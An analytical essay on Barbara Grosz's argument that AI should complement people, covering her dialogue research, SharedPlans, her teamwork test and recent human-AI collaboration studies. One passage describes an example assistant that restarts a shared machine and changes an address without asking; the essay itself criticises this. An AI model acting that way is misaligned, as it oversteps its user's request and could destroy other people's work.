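# Barbara Grosz's view that AI should complement people, not replace them

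## Who Barbara Grosz is and where her view came from

Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist who joined Harvard University in 1986 and became emerita in 2024, holds that artificial intelligence (AI) should complement people, not replace them. A system complements a person when it does part of a task so that the person keeps the role and does the rest better, and it replaces a person when it fills the role instead. "It would be a terrible mistake to replace people," she told the chemical company BASF's magazine in *Artificial intelligence will support people, not replace them*. She wants researchers to build systems that work as partners with people towards a shared goal.

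Grosz studied mathematics at Cornell. According to her curriculum vitae, she then moved to computer science at Berkeley and finished a doctorate there in 1977. By then she had worked for four years at SRI, a non-profit research institute in Menlo Park, California, where she stayed until she left for Harvard. She was president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, the field's scientific society in the United States, from 1993 to 1995. From 2015 to 2018 she chaired the standing committee of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that periodically reviews how AI affects work and daily life. The International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence gave her its prize for research excellence and credited her with work in natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language, and in collaboration among several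 agents, whether people or programs (IJCAI, 2015). Her work on language forced her to study collaboration, and her view of what AI is for grew out of that.

### The Wizard of Oz experiments

The computer scientist Alan Kay suggested that Grosz write her thesis on a program that would read a children's story and retell it from one character's point of view. But such stories turned out to carry so many cultural and social lessons that ordinary conversation was easier to understand. Two researchers at SRI, Bill Paxton and Ann Robinson, then drew her into a project on speech understanding, where her job was to build the part of the system that dealt with context. In *Smart Enough to Talk With Us?*, the 2018 text of a lecture she gave on receiving a lifetime award, Grosz recalls that everyone in the speech projects of the early 1970s knew that context mattered, but nobody had yet worked out how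 to program it.

Grosz wanted to see how people rely on context when they talk to a machine, but no machine could talk yet, so she simulated one. She put an expert and an apprentice in separate rooms, connected them by teletype, and had the expert guide the apprentice through assembling a piece of equipment. A camera supplied still pictures on request. The apprentice believed that the expert was a computer. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University later called experiments of this kind "Wizard of Oz" experiments, and as far as Grosz knows, hers were the first.

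In one transcript, the expert is helping the apprentice remove a flywheel and says to loosen the two small setscrews that hold it to its shaft. The apprentice loosens them, but the wheel does not come off. The expert then recommends a tool called a wheelpuller and says to start by loosening "the screw in the center". The expert means a screw on the wheelpuller, though the only screws mentioned so far are the setscrews. A program that looked for the last screw mentioned would pick the wrong one. A human reader understands because the setscrew step is over and attention has moved to the wheelpuller.

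An even more striking case came at the end of the sessions in which apprentices assembled an air compressor. The expert would say "Plug it in" or "See if it works" half an hour after anyone had last mentioned the compressor, in a room full of other equipment. The apprentices all understood that "it" meant the compressor, as do people who read the transcripts.

Grosz concluded that the utterances in a dialogue form groups, rather than a string of sentences or a series of questions and answers. In a conversation about a task, the groups follow the steps of the task. She turned this into a method for a computer in *Establishing Context in Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Deutsch, 1975), published under the surname she then used. The method divided the program's network of concepts into "focus spaces", each holding only the concepts that belonged to the talk about one subtask. The spaces were arranged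 in the same hierarchy as the subtasks. To identify which wrench or screw a phrase referred to, the program could start with the space for the current step instead of searching everything it had stored.

These conversations were very favourable cases, since one person gave instructions, the other followed them, and both wanted a working compressor. The setting also complicates the later slogan about replacement. In her 2018 account, Grosz describes the expert as someone "who was eventually to be replaced by the system". This partly just describes the method, in which a person stands in for the program until it is finished. But the finished program would have done an instructor's job, complementing the apprentice and replacing the expert, so whether a system complements or replaces people can depend on whose role one considers.

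### Conversation as joint action

Whether the finding held beyond the workshop was the question Grosz took up with Candace Sidner, a researcher at the company BBN Laboratories. Grosz and Sidner, in *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse*, a paper of 1986, answered that nearly all discourse is "task-oriented" in some sense, provided that one counts mental and linguistic tasks along with physical ones. Because the word "task" suggested compressors, they spoke of intentions instead. Their theory has three parts:

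- The linguistic structure consists of the utterances themselves, which group into segments much as words group into phrases.
- The intentional structure consists of the purposes behind the segments. One purpose can serve another, as loosening the setscrews serves removing the flywheel, and one may have to come before another.
- The attentional state is a record of what is salient at each moment. Grosz and Sidner modelled it as a stack: a new segment puts a new focus space on top, and the end of the segment takes that space off again.

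The third part depends on the second, because how the purposes relate determines when a space goes onto the stack or comes off it. This is why the setscrews are no longer candidates once their step is done. The purposes succeed only if the other person recognises them. A compliment fails if the hearer does not see that it is one, whereas a shout of "boo" can startle someone who has no idea what the shouter intended.

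Grosz and Sidner applied the scheme to an essay from a rhetoric textbook on the harm that movies do to the young. The essay's main purpose, to persuade parents and teachers to protect children from seeing too many movies, becomes explicit only in the last sentence. This example illustrates the theory more than it tests it. There was also limited evidence on whether people agree about where segments begin and end. In an informal study, several people divided up the same dialogues in roughly the same way but disagreed about the utterances at the boundaries.

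Researchers had built earlier programs for understanding requests on the assumption that a speaker has a goal, which the hearer works out and then carries out. Grosz and Sidner (1988), in *Plans for Discourse*, called this the "master-slave assumption" and rejected it. They suspected that researchers had overlooked it because they studied single exchanges. The hearer looks like a servant in one request and reply, but over a longer conversation two people often make a plan together that neither had at the start.

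Grosz and Sidner give the example of two children, one with blue blocks and one with green, who decide to build a tower of both colours. The children have one plan, with parts for each of them. If they had two private plans, the first child would plan a blue tower with gaps in it and the second would plan a green tower with gaps in the right places to match, and nobody builds towers that way. Grosz and Sidner concluded from this that a theory of conversation needs plans that belong to several agents at once, which they called SharedPlans.

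Grosz and Sidner's claim that discourse is collaborative is weaker than it sounds, since people also quarrel, haggle and bluff. It does not imply that everyone who talks has a common aim outside the talk. Grosz and Sidner allow that a speaker may want to hide a plan that would fail if the hearer saw through it. They also distinguish collaborating on some matter in the world, such as writing a paper together, from collaborating on the conversation itself, such as taking turns and saying enough for the other to follow. Two opponents in a debate collaborate only in the second way. This distinction matters less for a machine whose purpose is to help, because it cannot help without some understanding of what the other person wants.

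By Grosz's account, several planning researchers told the two of them to think harder, because they thought existing models of a single agent's plans were enough. Some of those researchers later built their own models of teamwork. Earlier, the linguist Noam Chomsky had warned her that nobody could formalise dialogue, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had told her that how people think was irrelevant to the field.

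### From talk to teamwork

If talk serves purposes, a machine that talks well has to identify what its partner is trying to do. Someone who remarks that it is warm in here wants the temperature lowered. Grosz told Harvard Gazette's *AI evolution* in 2002 that a computer that took the words at face value might thank the speaker and report "fact recorded". The phone assistants of the 2010s made the same kind of mistake. Grosz reports that one answered a question about the nearest gas station with a list of sixteen. When the user asked which ones were open, it offered to search the web for that question. The program did not take into account why a driver would want the list.

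A program that keeps track of a person's goal, the plan for reaching it and the help the person may need has much of what it needs to be a teammate, and some of this is useful even without conversation. That is roughly how Grosz moved to collaboration after several decades of research centred on dialogue. She says she also moved because the speech and language technology of the time was too weak to take the work on dialogue much further.

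### Two meanings of "replace"

The argument so far concerns what a machine must know, but it does not settle what people should use the machine for. A machine might replace people in two senses, by imitating a human mind or by taking over a human role. Grosz objects to both, for different reasons.

AI research began with the goal of imitating people. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and when Grosz began her work in the 1970s, language was still the main test of machine intelligence, according to Harvard Magazine (2019). She thinks imitation is the wrong goal. In a lecture covered by The Daily Texan's *Harvard professor suggests new approach to artificial intelligence* (2017), she called Turing's test too philosophical to guide researchers' aims. She had already proposed a different question, about teamwork,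 in a 2012 paper. She also criticizes how the field has developed. The abstract of a talk in UC Irvine's *From the Turing Test to Smart Partners* (2017) describes most AI research as an effort to build intelligent machines without regard to how they interact with people. If human intelligence is thoroughly social, as she believes, such research leaves out a large part of what researchers hope to reproduce.

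Grosz objects on ethical grounds to machines that take over people's roles. Her objection concerns patients, pupils and others who depend on a person in the role, and employers who would remove that person to save money.

Imitating people and replacing them are different things. An automated telephone menu takes over a receptionist's work without resembling a mind, and Grosz lists customer service among the jobs that systems already do badly, taking up other people's time and effort. A program that could pass for a human being might be used only to assist people. An argument against imitation as a research goal is therefore not an argument for keeping doctors or teachers in their jobs. Grosz's objection is that imitation is a poor aim, not that machines are bad at it, so a machine that achieved it would not refute her. She did say in 2017 that computers could not pass Turing's test, and repeated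 the point in 2019 about the voice assistants then on sale, but both remarks predate the chatbots built on large language models, which learn to produce language from very large amounts of text.

### From "servant" to "smart partner"

Grosz came to emphasize the contrast with replacement only gradually. In the 2002 interview with the Harvard Gazette, she contrasted a partner with dull software, saying that for almost any task "you'd rather have it be your partner, not an (unthinking) servant". Her example was a computer that cannot find a photo the user wants to put into a document. The usual program stopped to report the failure and waited for a click. A partner would tell the user that it was looking in other folders and keep searching unless the user canceled. This seemingly small change requires the program to judge whether to search, where to look and in what order.

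Grosz wanted the computer to behave "more like a capable assistant than a pen". With her Harvard colleague Stuart Shieber she had built an experimental program, Writer's Aid, that searched bibliographies for a reference, let the writer choose among the results and inserted the citation in the right format. The writer stays in charge, so the program clearly complements the writer. But a human research assistant might have done the same work, and the interview does not cover what would happen to that assistant. Grosz was troubled then that people had to adapt to computers. She returned to the theme in October 2008, in her first lecture as dean of Harvard's Radcliffe Institute, where she called for systems "that adapt to us" (Harvard Gazette, 2009).

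Meanwhile, computer use had shifted from individuals to groups. The abstract of Grosz's lecture *Beyond Mice and Menus*, a title she also used for a 2005 essay, notes that the internet had made it normal for many people and computers to work together across distance and time. It describes the new challenge as building computers that could serve as "collaborative team members".

In July 2016, Grosz gave her award lecture, "From the Turing Test to Smart Partners: Is Your System Smart Enough to Work ...", at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in New York. At the same conference, she sat on a panel about "human-aware" AI, meaning systems that take account of the people around them. She said there that designing smart systems to work well with people is "an imperative, not an option". CIO's *How 'human-aware' AI could save us from the robopocalypse* also reports her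 view that AI should be a complement for human intelligence and not a replacement, which could fit either meaning of "complement".

"Imperative" is much stronger than her claim in 2002, which was only that a partner is more useful than a servant. In 2016 she argued that unless the field learned to build systems that take account of people, its products would "in many situations" lack the intelligence that the name AI promises. In the abstract of a keynote the following year, *Smart Enough to Work With Us?*, Dumais and Grosz describe the ability to work with others as essential to truly intelligent behaviour. This is a claim about what intelligence is, and the qualifier "in many situations" matters because a program that checks a long calculation overnight needs no teammate. The claim is most plausible where the task itself involves other people, whose aims the machine has to discover and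 whose plans may change while it works.

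## What makes a computer a partner and not a tool

In her presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle in August 1994, Grosz set out what a computer would need to collaborate. The association's magazine printed the address in 1996. She compared three sentences: Sandy wrote the paper with a fountain pen, Sandy wrote the paper with Pat, and Sandy wrote the paper with the computer. The pen only left marks on paper. Pat produced words, paragraphs, maybe whole sections, and ideas. Grosz placed the computers of 1994 between the pen and Pat, since they could correct spelling but could not help with an outline, pick out the important points or write a section.

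Grosz chose the example for its grammar, and remarked in a note that help with writing papers was not something to aim for any time soon. Language models now do everything on Pat's list, but contributing a great deal isn't enough to make something a partner in Grosz's sense. She defined interaction as acting on someone or something, and collaboration as working jointly with others, which depends on what the parties intend. She showed a picture of two mice in a maze, one using the other as a step to get over a wall. The picture doesn't show whether the mice are collaborating, because the top mouse may have paid the bottom one. A failed climb would reveal the difference, because partners would then look for another way out together.

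Grosz took her example of a computer that behaves like a partner from the work of Karen Lochbaum, who had applied Grosz's theory to dialogue. A user wants to repair the connection between two machines called Mars and Saturn, and asks the system to send a test signal from one to the other. Saturn is down, so the test can't run. An ordinary program would report the error and stop, but this one tells the user that it will take care of Saturn first, restarts the machine, runs the test and reports that it worked. The user then asks the system to verify the address that Mars holds for Saturn. The address is wrong. Although the user asked only for a check, the system corrects the address and tells the user, because the purpose of the check was to get the connection working.

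### What a group plan requires

SharedPlans, the theory of group plans that Grosz began with Sidner and extended with the computer scientist Sarit Kraus, describes what must be true of partners for them to collaborate. A person with an individual plan knows how to do something, can carry out the steps and intends to do so. Grosz called this knowledge a recipe. A group plan requires more, which she illustrated with the example of Phil and Betsy, who agree to cook dinner. Phil will make the main course, Betsy will make the appetizer, and they will make the dessert together.

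- **Mutual belief in a recipe.** Phil and Betsy agree on the courses and on who makes each one, and each knows that the other has agreed.
- **Individual or group plans for the parts.** Phil has his own plan for the main course and Betsy has hers for the appetizer, while the dessert needs a smaller group plan.
- **Intentions that the group act.** Both intend that they make dinner together, which keeps them working until the meal is on the table.
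- **Intentions that partners succeed.** Phil intends that Betsy be able to make her appetizer. He therefore leaves her the pan she needs, and he may offer to buy her ingredients when he goes shopping.

The intentions about the group and about partners are what Grosz and Kraus called intending-that. Earlier planning programs had worked with intentions to do something oneself. Grosz did not try to define intending-that in her address, but she illustrated it with a professor and a student who write different sections of one paper. The professor intends that the student be able to write his sections. She does not plan or write them for him, but she must not ask him for a software demonstration just before the deadline, and she may step in if she notices that he needs help.

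Partners do not need to know everything about each other's plans. Betsy has to know enough about the main course to choose an appetizer that goes with it and to avoid needing the same pan at the same time. Grosz left open how much partners need to know. Partners also usually do not settle the whole recipe in advance. They plan a little, act, learn something and plan again, so they have to keep talking.

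Grosz also reused the example of the two-colour tower in 1994, this time with blue and red blocks. If the red builder runs out of blocks and the builders have only private plans, the blue builder has no reason to help or to redesign the tower, whereas under a joint plan the shortage is a problem for both.

Grosz used house painting to distinguish collaboration from contracting. In one version, Bill and Leslie agree to paint their house together, with Leslie scraping and preparing the surface and Bill painting it. In the other, Sharon hires Leslie to do the preparation. Leslie does the same work in both versions and goes to the same hardware store for supplies. As Sharon's contractor, she has no obligation to pick up the paint while she is there, but as Bill's partner, she must at least consider it. She may still decide against it, for instance because she came by bicycle and cannot carry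 the cans.

By this standard, many people who use AI agents today are in Sharon's position, because they hand over a task and get a result back. The painting case shows that a system can do its own part of a job perfectly and still not be a partner. It does not show that collaboration is always better than a contract, and sometimes a contract is exactly what people want.

### Does collaboration have to come first?

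Grosz concluded that researchers must design collaboration into a system from the start and cannot patch it on later. She argued that a system without some mechanism for working jointly cannot form plans for joint activity. But she did not mean that every such system must reason explicitly about beliefs and intentions. Michael Bender and Donna Slonim, for example, studied robots that had to map a network of one-way streets whose junctions all looked alike. They proved that two robots could learn every such map in a reasonable (polynomial) time without using pebbles to mark their way, whereas one robot could not, even with a fixed number of pebbles. Bender and Slonim had written the collaboration into the algorithm, so the robots did not negotiate or model each other's minds.

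Guy Hoffman's *A Reading of Barbara J. Grosz's Collaborative Systems* (2003), a short commentary published among MIT's course materials, objects that the address does not clearly support its main claim. Grosz shows at length that collaboration differs from contracting and from mere interaction but, as Hoffman rightly points out, this does not establish when engineers have to build it in. Language models give another reason to doubt the claim. Developers first train them to predict text, and only afterwards to follow instructions and hold a conversation. That looks a lot like patching collaboration in later, and the results are useful enough to count against a strict reading of Grosz's claim. A weaker reading is still plausible, that skill at a task does not by itself bring commitment to a partner's success, so someone has to add that commitment at some stage.

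Hoffman also thought commitment was the wrong thing to ask about in machines, because they would remain subordinate to people in any scenario he could think of and are "therefore by definition committed to the human's goals". This argument is less convincing, because obedience does not ensure commitment in Grosz's sense, which extends to what the user was trying to do. A program that checks the address for Saturn, reports that it is wrong and stops has obeyed its user completely, but the connection still does not work. Hoffman did find one part of Grosz's speech important, her point that a machine recovering from an error should keep the common goal in view and tell its human partner about failures and obstacles.

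### The teamwork test

The conditions for a group plan concern what partners believe and intend, which nobody can observe directly in a machine. In 2012, the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, Grosz proposed looking at teamwork, which people can observe. Turing had predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator in his game would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Grosz (2012), in *What Question Would Turing Pose Today?*, suggested that he would now ask whether a computer could work on a team over the long term, in uncertain and changing conditions, so that the people on the team "will not notice it is not human".

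To pass Grosz's teamwork test, a machine must not baffle people or keep reminding them that it isn't human. It doesn't have to act like a person or be mistaken for one. Her example of baffling behaviour was when Watson, the IBM program that played *Jeopardy!*, answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities.

Teammates in the test also use language for real purposes, whereas the players in Turing's game talk only to win. The test runs for much longer than five minutes. It also allows partial success, since a system can begin with simple group activities, almost pass, and improve. To do well, Grosz wrote, a system would need models of its teammates' knowledge, abilities and preferences, and would have to work out what to tell each of them and when. A year later, in the abstract of her talk *A Multi-Agent Systems "Turing Challenge"*, she judged that systems of the time would pass only in very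 simple situations.

The proposal is vaguer than Turing's. Grosz gave no duration or pass mark, and it is not obvious what "not notice" means for a team that has known from the first day which member is the computer. Taken literally, the test would also fail a machine for being too good, because a teammate that reads a thousand pages in a minute is clearly not human. Grosz handled this better in the 2017 lecture that The Daily Texan covered, where she asked whether people would notice that the teammate was not human "or think it's stupid". The added words refer to the failures that damage teamwork.

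### When to interrupt

Bad timing is one cause of such failures. Partners need to hear about problems, but constant reports are a nuisance. Grosz and her colleagues Ece Kamar and Ya'akov Gal worked on a rule for this, which the 2012 paper sums up as informing a partner if the expected utility of doing so is greater than the cost. The paper's example is a driver who has two possible routes home, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an observer who has to decide whether to interrupt.

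The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Grosz. Suppose the observer learns that a road is closed. Telling the driver saves her 15 minutes if she was going to take that road and nothing if she was not, and the interruption is as bad for her as losing 2 minutes. If the closure is on the likely route, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 minutes, so the observer should speak. If it is on the unlikely route, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 minutes, so the observer should keep quiet. Interrupting is worthwhile whenever the probability that she was going to take the closed road is above 2/15, or about 13 per cent.

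The arithmetic is easy, but the observer must first estimate what the driver is planning, what the news is worth to her and how much an interruption would bother her. An observer that mixes up the two routes will apply the rule correctly and still interrupt her needlessly.

Language-model agents can also talk too much when they work with each other. *AgentWorld* (2026) tested four models on 100 group tasks and 100 variants of them. Even for the best model, less than a third of the agents' actions contributed causally to success. GPT-5 Mini spent 26 per cent of its actions on chat in the tasks it failed. Most of the four models were small or older, so stronger ones may do better.

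### Whose place, and whose decision?

A machine that passed Grosz's teamwork test could also take a human teammate's place. A computer passes if it can fill a position on a team without causing trouble, and an employer could take a pass as a reason to stop hiring people for that position. Grosz's definition of success would then contribute to the replacement she opposes. She also called the division of labour an essential design choice, and she wanted systems that help people solve problems that neither people nor computers could solve as easily alone. But these aims are not part of the test, and a machine that merely duplicated a human colleague would pass it. A test of whether a machine complements people would have to compare a team that gains the machine with the same team when the machine replaces a member.

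Another difficulty is deciding who has authority. In her 1994 address, Grosz illustrated collaboration with three specialists who must together plan treatment for a patient with a heart attack, pneumonia and emphysema. She described them as a team of equals, with no doctor managing the others, but did not say who decides if they cannot agree. Elsewhere in the address, she left open the choice between a team leader and an equal partnership, saying it depended on flexibility, robustness and communication overhead. These engineering criteria don't cover who is responsible for a mistake. Even the helpful system in the network example restarts Saturn without asking, which could wipe out the work of anyone using it.

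However, her theory does not require this equality. The professor and the student do not have equal standing, yet they meet all the conditions for a group plan. A machine could likewise intend that its partner succeed, offer its own view of the recipe and still leave the decision to a person. Other researchers have made this a requirement. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AI* (Stefik, 2023) builds on ten challenges for making automation a team player, which Gary Klein and colleagues published in 2004. One of them is "being directable". On that view, the system in the network example should have asked before restarting a machine that other people might be using. The rule about interruptions supports the same conclusion, because a restart could do a lot of harm and a question would disrupt the person only a little.

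### Language models on both tests

Machines have now passed Turing's test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had 284 people, a mix of undergraduates and paid online participants, play 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang, and 36 per cent of the time without that persona. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time. In a further 396 games that lasted 15 minutes, they chose GPT-5 with the persona 59 per cent of the time.

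The result holds in some, but not yet all, other settings. The researchers behind *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish version with 36 games, expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. Their judges' final answers were right 47 per cent of the time and wrong 44 per cent. Speech has been harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which covered older systems such as GPT-4o, listeners judged the best system to be human 37.8 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 87 per cent for real speakers.

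These games support Grosz's complaint that imitation is a poor guide to what she cares about. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Giving the model a persona made the difference between passing and failing, but it did not make the model any better at helping someone. Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of "substitutability", meaning whether a system can stand in for a person unnoticed, which is close to the opposite of what Grosz wants to measure.

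The closest evidence on AI working with people comes from *Kolab* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026), a study that recorded 115 hours of work by 50 professionals from 40 occupations, including architects, lawyers and music producers. Each brought problems from their own job that needed at least five connected steps, and worked on them with the AI system Claude in two sessions of about an hour each. The researchers traced what happened to 692 of Claude's contributions, including those that people took into other software. The professionals adopted 65.9 per cent unchanged, modified 19.1 per cent and rejected 15.0 per cent. One architect, for example, kept the zoning of a floor plan that Claude had drawn but rebuilt the walls to fix the lobby and storage areas. Lawyers modified 41 per cent of what they received, about twice the share in any other field.

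So the systems contribute a good deal, as Pat did. Hayati and colleagues also tested whether the systems understand the person they are working with. They showed models a recording up to the moment when the AI delivered its output, and asked whether the professional would adopt, modify or reject it. A perfect score was 1, and always answering "adopt" would score 0.27. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.49, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.51 on about half of the cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted adoption for 71 per cent of the outputs that people rejected. When the models estimated how satisfied the professionals were with the collaboration, all of them had a larger average error than if they had guessed the most common rating every time.

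Grosz's rule about interruptions depends on this kind of estimate, because an agent that predicts its work will be accepted has no reason to ask a question first. The models were only given recordings, though, while an agent in the middle of a job could ask the person directly. Showing the models more of the preceding work did not consistently improve their forecasts. Two hours with each professional is also much shorter than the long term in Grosz's test, over which a person and a machine might learn each other's habits.

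## Why she thinks replacing people is a mistake

In 1994 Grosz complained that computers did too little for the people who used them. By the 2010s she was also warning against using them to replace people. AI had come into wide use by then. She told Ford (2018) in *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, that in the 1970s she had not expected AI to make a difference in the world during her lifetime. Once companies had working AI systems, they could also use them to replace staff.

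In an interview with BASF's magazine, Grosz said that replacing people would be "a terrible mistake," referring to physicians and teachers. She had been asked where AI would have the biggest impact, and mentioned vehicles, health care and education, but she raised the question of replacement only for those two professions. The magazine introduced her as chair of the Stanford study, so the interview must have taken place between 2015 and 2018. In a lecture at the University of Georgia, she applied the claim to people in general, because all systems are likely to meet conditions or questions that their creators did not anticipate.

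Grosz makes her case in pieces, across several interviews and lectures. Put together, it has four premises:

1. People and machines have different strengths.
2. Every system will meet conditions that its makers did not foresee.
3. In medicine and teaching, knowing the patient or pupil in depth is part of the service.
4. Engineers and companies choose whether to complement people or replace them, and they often choose replacement to save money.

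The claims about strengths and unforeseen conditions depend on what machines can do, so technical progress can weaken them. Grosz partly concedes this, since she told Ford only that people and computers would have complementary abilities "for the foreseeable future". The claim about medicine and teaching depends on what patients and pupils need, which changes much less. The claim about choice is not itself an objection to replacement, but her warning would be pointless without it.

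Grosz's example of a bad choice is customer service. Callers used to reach a person, and good agents understood the problem and solved it. Then companies hired lower-paid people who could only follow a script, and later replaced them with software. Grosz thinks this led to bad jobs and bad service. But she told Ford that replacing people is a problem "if the system isn't fully capable of doing the task". That objection wouldn't apply to a system that handled every call well, so her case for keeping doctors and teachers needs a reason beyond the failings of current software.

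### Patients, pupils and suspects

Grosz told BASF that AI will do great things with large amounts of data. But she said patients need "a physician who knows them in depth", and that data processing does not give the same view into a patient.

Many patients have no such physician. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the richer countries of the OECD (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). A machine that advises people who had nobody to ask does not replace anyone, and Grosz herself was enthusiastic about using AI to deliver health care in poor communities. A harder objection is that a system with a patient's complete record might have more information about her than a doctor who sees her for ten minutes. Grosz would have to answer that knowing a patient takes more than having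 the facts about her. That is plausible when the patient is deciding whether to continue a painful treatment, but much less plausible when she has an ear infection.

In her example from teaching, a class of 30 or 40 students work at computers, too many for the teacher to follow at once. Software detects who has stopped paying attention or run into difficulty and shows the teacher who needs help and why, so that she can help them. Grosz said her group had been building this kind of system. It clearly complements the teacher, but a system's design does not determine how many people an employer keeps. A school short of money could use the same software to give her 80 students and dismiss a colleague.

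Grosz's main project in medicine began with a sabbatical in California in 2011–12, when she wanted to see whether her theory of collaboration could be of practical use. She worked with Lee Sanders, a paediatrician at Stanford, on the care of children with complex conditions, who may see 12 to 15 care providers. These providers often know little about each other's work, and Grosz complained that electronic health records did nothing to help them coordinate. In theory, they could already coordinate through a care plan shared by the whole team, but Amir, Grosz and colleagues (2014) reported in *AI Support of Teamwork for Coordinated Care of Children with Complex Conditions* that teams rarely used such plans. The researchers designed a system called GoalKeeper to help providers use them, and began work on algorithms for deciding what information to share with whom.

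Both parts apply SharedPlans, in which partners share a goal but need to know only some of each other's plans. A pilot trial of the system, registered as Stanford University's *GoalKeeper*, enrolled 67 participants and gave families access for four months. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results, so the project is better evidence of what Grosz means by complementing people than of how well the approach works.

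GoalKeeper is her most convincing example because it does work the doctors were not doing. But a hospital could have hired a nurse to coordinate the care instead. According to The Daily Texan's account of her 2017 lecture, she also hoped AI could keep such networks organized without the professionals needing to consult each other. That would save time, but doctors may learn what their colleagues are worried about through some of those consultations.

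Crime prediction differs from these cases because the person most affected is not a client. Police and courts use statistical systems to estimate who is likely to commit a crime, reoffend or become a victim. In her lecture at the University of Georgia, Grosz said such estimates should supplement the information behind a decision, not make the decision. Her premise about unforeseen conditions applies here because a defendant may have circumstances that the system has no data on, and a judge can ask about them. She could also argue that a defendant is owed reasons from someone who can answer for them. However, an official who always follows the estimate is letting it make the decision, whatever the rules say, so keeping a person in the role protects the defendant only if that person sometimes disagrees with the estimate for good reasons.

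### Her objection to general AI

Grosz told Ford that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match the full range of human abilities, was not the right direction and that the focus on it was "ethically dangerous". She argued that it draws attention to mass unemployment and robots running amok, which she considered very far in the future, and away from the harm that existing systems were already doing. She also thought it a poor use of the field's money and intelligence. When Ford said that many of her colleagues wanted to build independent, alien intelligences, she answered, "They read too much science fiction!" She had also rejected the omniscient AI of fiction as a goal in the Texas lecture a year earlier.

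She did not say that AGI was impossible. She recalled a fellow student in the late 1970s who predicted that AI would never amount to anything, and took this as a warning against making predictions. But she named two obstacles. First, developers would need data on the behaviour of a great many people, which they could hardly collect ethically. Second, every existing system was specialized, and none could move flexibly from one domain to another. Language models have largely overcome the second obstacle. The professionals whom Hayati and colleagues recorded used the same system for floor plans, contracts and music.

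The leading laboratories still pursue the goal she rejected. Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that he expects it within two to three years. If he is even roughly right, Grosz was wrong to place AGI in the distant future, and concern about unemployment is no longer a distraction from present problems.

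Her objection to the goal itself holds up better. The laboratories define success by what people can do, so a system that succeeds could take over any job that consists of thinking. Employers could still choose to use it to complement people, but nobody could defend keeping a person in a job by pointing to a cognitive ability the machine lacks. They would have to argue from what people want from each other, or from who should answer for a decision.

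### People, machines and the two together

If people and machines have different strengths, a person with a machine should do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), at MIT, tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in October 2024 (MIT Sloan, 2024). They measured the results in Hedges' g, roughly the difference in average performance in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

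The result depended heavily on who was stronger to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One research team had run the same design on different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

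If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right about 95 per cent of the time on the birds (1 − 0.19 × 0.27) and 88 per cent of the time on the hotel reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27). The bird-watchers got most of the available benefit, but the people judging reviews got none, probably because people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust the AI, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest.

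This is a problem for Grosz's argument, because AI has improved a lot since 2023 and now outperforms people on many more tasks. The trials in medicine show the same pattern. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave written cases to 70 American clinicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when the AI gave its opinion after theirs and 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it.

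An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant gain for physicians who used an ordinary chatbot. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement in their trial to its collaborative design, which would support Grosz's view that partnership has to be designed. But other differences between the two trials may have contributed. The AI's analysis was also meant to be independent, yet it often repeated the clinician's diagnoses when it was given them first, which made it less useful as a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the AI was given them first, and 3 per cent of the time when it was not.

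People defer to machines as well. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease, first without help and then with an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. When the AI was wrong, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if its sources seemed to support it, and in 2 of 25 if the sources seemed not to. The study's figures imply that the AI was right on 87.5 per cent of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, so here too the physicians probably did worse than the AI advising them.

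Others rely on AI too little. At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a study of 227 radiologists. An AI model outperformed 78 per cent of them on one measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest. In Grosz's terms, this would replace radiologists on the easy scans while complementing them on the hard ones.

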